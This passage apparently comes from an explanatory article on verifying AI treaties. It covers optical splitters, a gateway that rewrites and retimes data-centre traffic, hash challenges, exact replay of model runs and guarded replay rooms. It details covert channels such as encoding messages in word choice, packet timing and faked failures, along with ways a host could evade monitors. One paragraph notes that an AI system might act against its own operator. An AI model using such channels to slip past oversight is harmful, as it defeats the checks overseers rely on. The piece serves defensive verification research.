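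Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. According to Barnett, states that do not trust the monitoring of chips could demand to see everything the chips run. As a last resort, states could disconnect their chips from power and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Seals and cameras are well suited to guarding a disconnected cable, but the host would lose all the income and other benefits of running its AI systems.

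## Designs that need no chip both sides trust

Nobody can yet prove that a modern chip contains no hidden switch. Researchers have built one by altering only the impurities that control how parts of a chip conduct, without adding a circuit or changing the layout. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore advises giving low priority to developing AI chips and other general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust.

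Cankaya's own designs follow Simmons's principle that each party should have to trust only the part it contributed. Each side makes its own processors and uses them to check the other side's. The only components that both sides must trust carry light and do no computing.

### Parts made of glass

The most important shared component is the passive optical splitter. In the simplest type, the maker fuses the cores of two glass fibres, so light entering through one leaves through both. Each side gets a copy of the signal, and the splitter has no logic that could alter it. Inspectors can check the joint with a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy the splitter, they can unplug one without warning, take it to a laboratory and fit a spare.

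A splitter does not stop the receiver from sending signals back along the fibre. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, helps prevent this. The parties can also build the sending end with a laser but no detector, and the receiving end with a detector but no laser. Splitters on both sides of the isolator would reveal any light travelling the wrong way.

### A packet leaves the data centre

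Cankaya and colleagues use these parts in the Secure Gateway Device, which would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop the host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The gateway would read and rewrite the network traffic of the host's own servers, whereas in the missile-silo plan the host checked the messages sent by the monitor's device.

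Suppose a user asks a question and the model answers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Each token travels in its own packet. The payload is about 200 bytes long, and the headers in front of it contain addresses and connection numbers. The packet passes through the gateway like this:

1. The gateway receives the packet before the data centre encrypts it for the journey to the user, so it can read everything in it.
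2. It overwrites every header field that the server could have chosen freely. Some fields get agreed random numbers, and padding becomes zeros.
3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. A hash processor that the monitor trusts hashes the payload, usually together with those of other packets, and sends only the hash towards the monitor.
5. A device belonging to the host receives the hash and sends it on at a time of the host's choosing. Splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's device sent.

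Step 2 matters because headers leave a lot of room for hidden messages. A server that opens a connection can typically choose from 28,232 port numbers, enough to hide almost 15 bits. The gateway replaces the server's choice and stores about 200 bytes for each connection so that it can translate the replies.

The replacement numbers have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But if one side supplied them, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides produce them with a joint coin flip. Each side's random number device commits to a number before either reveals its own. The gateway then compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the host's number is 1011 and the monitor's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side's number is random. The side that reveals last could still refuse to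 reveal its number when it dislikes the result, so the parties would have to treat repeated refusals as suspicious.

The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and the gateway uses them strictly in order, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip. Both sides watch the gateway's output through splitters and can check that it used the right number each time.

Without step 3, the servers could signal through timing. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 625,000 of these packets in 10 milliseconds, so the number sent in each 10-millisecond window could encode about 19 bits. The order of packets from different connections could encode far more. The gateway would therefore send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in a fixed order. The servers could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

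Step 5 protects the host, because the monitor's hash processor receives every customer's conversations and could leak some of them to the monitor. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, which the host recalculates from its own copy of the packets. The host's device also converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the colour or timing of the original pulses.

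| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random number devices | Each side relies on its own | Both commit before either reveals |
| Hash processor | Monitor | The host recalculates every hash |
| Device that forwards the hashes | Host | The monitor's processor compares what it sent with what the device passed on |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both inspect them |

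The monitor's processor can send messages to the monitor only through the host's device, so if it notices that the host has altered a hash, the host can block the alarm. Signing the hashes would let the monitor detect the alteration itself, provided that the signature method leaves the signer no choices that could be used to hide a message. The monitor still couldn't tell a blocked alarm from a cable fault. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems.

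A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so the monitor might also guess the text behind a hash, as it could with a single power reading. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out passages of up to about seven tokens in a month, assuming 1,000 plausible choices for each token. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for every 100 packets. Hashing more packets together is safer, because ten tokens would not protect a stock phrase that the model uses thousands of times a day. Unpredictable details in the payload, such as a precise time, also help.

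### Commit now, challenge later

The monitor stores the hashes, and the host stores the data they were computed from. Months later, the monitor can pick any hash and demand the matching data, which go to a secure facility rather than to the monitor. The host cannot substitute a harmless conversation, because the substitute's hash would not match.

The facility then asks the model the same questions again and checks that the answers produce the same hash. In one example, each hash covers 150 packets, and two questions produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the host must supply both questions, both answers and the point where the hash cuts off the second answer.

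The monitor needs to check surprisingly few records. If a share p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − p, and k of them are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. The size of the data centre does not affect this chance, provided there are many records and the challenges are chosen at random.

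Passing these challenges is strong evidence against large-scale cheating but weak evidence against rare violations. If the host hid one forbidden conversation among a billion permitted ones, 3,200 challenges would have about 1 chance in 300,000 of finding it. The formula also covers only records that exist. A host that declares 100 chips idle and trains a model on them creates no false record, as long as nothing about the training leaves through the gateway. Detecting this requires a separate account of every chip's work.

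### What the gateway would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. With one packet and one hash per token, the monitor would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the host about 1,260 petabytes of data. The host's disks would cost about €22.5 million, at €500 for each 28-terabyte disk, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre that size.

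These figures are deliberately high. Putting ten tokens in each packet and hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the monitor's share to 0.2 petabytes. But the estimate leaves out the spare copies the host would need. If 1 per cent of the records were on failed disks, 3,200 challenges would hit about 32 of those records, and the monitor could not tell a lost record from a withheld one.

Retiming would delay packets by 10 to 100 milliseconds. Somebody chatting with a model would hardly notice, but chips training a model together could not tolerate the delay, so the gateway suits only links that leave the data centre. In an earlier research note, Cankaya estimated that taps on those links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's total cost, compared with roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent for taps on internal links.

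A working demonstration device would plausibly cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. This estimate excludes the cost of having specialists spend a long time trying to break the device, which any state would want before relying on it.

### What could still leak out

The gateway does not change the words of an answer, and those words are by far the largest remaining channel for hidden messages. A model usually has several reasonable next words and picks one at random, so a dishonest server could instead choose words that encode a message. Re-running the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this manipulation. But if rounding can make the second run differ slightly, the checker has to tolerate small deviations, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these can hide about 0.1 bits per token.

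| Channel | Estimate for 200,000 chips | Time to leak a 1-terabyte model | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | 40 megabits a second | Under 3 days | Exact replay |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Millions of years | Look for suspicious failure rates, or add random interruptions |

Both estimates assume that the cluster is working at full capacity, and the first also assumes that the host controls every answer. The second is for data encoded in the exact moment at which a server breaks off an answer. At 96 failures a day and 13 bits per failure, this method carries about 1,250 bits a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough for a short result, such as the answer to a question that took a million chip-hours to work out.

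The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages sent to the servers. Users can write whatever they like, so the host can hide instructions in ordinary-looking questions.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Exact replay would close the largest channel, but computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add billions of numbers, in an order that can change with the number of questions they process together. A tiny difference occasionally changes a word, and every later word depends on it.

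*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that these rounding errors are deterministic, though they look random. Someone else can repeat a run bit for bit if the host records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many questions were processed together at each step. Only the number of questions changes while a model is answering users, so the log needs one extra whole number per step. Cankaya reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips in software, without using those chips. The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer.

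That demonstration used a small model with about 4 billion parameters, and Cankaya had not optimised the emulator for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading production model repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed, which suggests the method could work at scale.

Cankaya published the working paper as a draft to attract corrections, and exact replay drew some of the sharpest criticism. One reader objected that it requires every library, compiler and custom program in a data centre to behave repeatably, and that any software update could break it. The reader said the requirement would also burden honest companies, and that both honest and forbidden work would move to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal when models answer questions, and the reader accepted this.

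The critic did not accept this method for training, where each step starts from the result of the one before. To check step 50,000, the monitor needs the model's exact state after step 49,999. If the host saved that state once an hour on a cluster of 10,000 chips, replaying one interval would take about 10,000 chip-hours. A facility with 100 similar chips would need more than four days, if it could run the model at all. The author would start with models that answer users and rely on examining finished models until methods for checking training are ready, which is a serious limitation for any treaty meant to restrict training.

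### Three computers in a guarded room

The replay facility is the hardest part of the system to make acceptable, because model weights and customers' conversations go into it. Other proposals would use a cluster both sides trust. Cankaya would instead put three small clusters in a sealed room at the host's site. The host trusts one, the monitor trusts another and a third party trusts the last, and each has its own hardware, software and suppliers. Splitters feed all three the same data. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters' verdicts agree, and the verdict can be as short as the list of hashes they checked.

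The same principle applies to the network taps. Ideally, several simple devices from separate supply chains would each compute the hashes and compare the results. The taps would run no software and would not interpret the traffic, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to be sure of. Cankaya proposes pairing them with a small device that its owner does trust. The small device gives the fast chip the question but not the host's claimed answer, then compares that answer with the chip's. A chip that has not received the claimed answer cannot simply repeat it. But the host may have written the question, and could have hidden the answer in it for a rigged chip to find. This trick would have to work on all three clusters at once, so they should not all use AI chips from the same manufacturer.

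Cankaya concedes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that using the host's technology to catch the host's lies seems unreliable. The article's remedy is to isolate a copy of the host's system behind trusted taps and add a rougher check on a device that the monitor controls.

A disagreement between the clusters can leak information. The monitor could program its cluster to return a wrong verdict whenever a secret bit is 1, and would learn that the bit was 1 when no result came out. The parties would therefore agree on a maximum number of disagreements and investigate if there were more. Even a few leaked bits may matter, since the room contains the host's most valuable secrets.

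Cankaya also describes an alternative to the room, in which the host uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. None of the monitor's machines would then handle secret data. Such proofs are slow, but only a random sample of requests needs proving. One system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 of these chips could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. Leading models are much larger, and nobody has yet combined these proofs with exact reproduction of rounding errors, so the room remains the main plan for now.

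### Guards instead of seals

Cankaya does not expect seals and tamper-indicating enclosures to give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, and uses them only as an additional layer. Johnston's record of 244 defeated seals supports that caution. Physical monitoring takes their place:

- Cameras, sensors or guards continuously watch who enters the data centre, what devices they handle, the cables of the taps and the outer perimeter.
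- The monitor's sensors listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers, and send out nothing but an alarm.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of splitters, isolators, sensors and seals.
- Each side treats any chip made outside its own country as untrusted, whatever an inspection finds.

Posting guards from both sides at each site moves much of the trust from chips to people. Keeping one guard on duty day and night takes about five people, so one from each side at 200 sites would take around 2,000. Guards can be bribed, threatened or distracted. Cankaya suggests teams with diverse backgrounds whose members watch each other, but leaves the details to specialists in physical security.

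### A gateway guards only its own cable

All the calculations about leaks assume that traffic can leave only through the gateway. An unmonitored fibre would bypass it, just as a hidden cable bypasses a power meter, and a technician could carry a model out on a disk. Cankaya recommends placing taps at the edge of the building, where only a few fibres leave, and using several taps along a path to expose unexpected routes. Servers could also signal by radio or through the power lines. Filters, shielding and deliberate noise might hold such signals below a kilobit a second, which Cankaya considers much more realistic than stopping them entirely.

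A reader asked whether the scheme would have to forbid companies from training one model across several data centres. The author called this a difficult special case. He or she suggested treating each data centre as a separate unit and checking random samples of the traffic between them. The host would not know which fibre the monitor was sampling at any moment. The author also expects future data centres to be large enough that few companies will need to split their training between sites.

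The gateway also doesn't help at a data centre the monitor doesn't know about. Another reader pointed out that both sides therefore need at least a trusted system for tracking chips. The author agreed that the problem is very important but left it out of scope because it is more political than technical. Cankaya and colleagues likewise exclude undeclared computing. This is reasonable for an engineering paper, but a host that can hide 10,000 chips elsewhere has little reason to attack the gateway.

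Even at a declared site, the gateway controls what leaves but not what the chips do. A host could train a forbidden model inside the site, then abandon the treaty and take the finished model out. Detecting the training while it was under way would require taps on the internal links or a full account of the chips' work.

### When the checker has to use judgement

Software can check without much ambiguity whether a model is on an approved list. Cankaya also wants to verify vaguer rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns. For these, AI "inspector agents" running in the sealed room would read the sampled conversations and decide whether each one broke the rules.

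Several readers thought false alarms undermined the argument that a cheat needs to be caught only once. If the agents checked 10,000 conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would raise ten false alarms a day. A cheat could go unnoticed among them, just as it could among ordinary sensor faults. This criticism seems right, and the working paper doesn't answer it, though it lists the accuracy of such agents as an open question. A treaty that relied on lists of approved models would avoid most of the problem.

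Another objection was that the threat model includes only states and companies. An AI system acting against its own operator might not care about being caught, so the threat of punishment would not deter it. Another reader found the scheme too ambitious for the near future and wanted to start with cheap, rough methods, such as using data that cloud companies already collect to distinguish training from ordinary use. A suspicious result would trigger an inspection. The two approaches are compatible, and the rough one could start while engineers are still building the gateway.

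### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only as a Python program, which handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips could send out 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much.

Most of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. In 2020, university researchers programmed a network switch to rewrite headers and timing at high speed, though its users would have to trust whoever programmed it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve parallel circuits on a chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second. The buyer configures the circuits of this chip, a field-programmable gate array, after it is manufactured, so its maker cannot easily know in advance which circuit to sabotage.

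In June 2026, Cankaya reported that nobody had built the header-rewriting device as fixed circuits on such a chip. The engineering company Amodo Design was testing whether splitters leave enough light on the fastest links inside a data centre. It had also begun experiments on wiping a server's memory in a way a monitor could verify. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a hardware test of the complete gateway.
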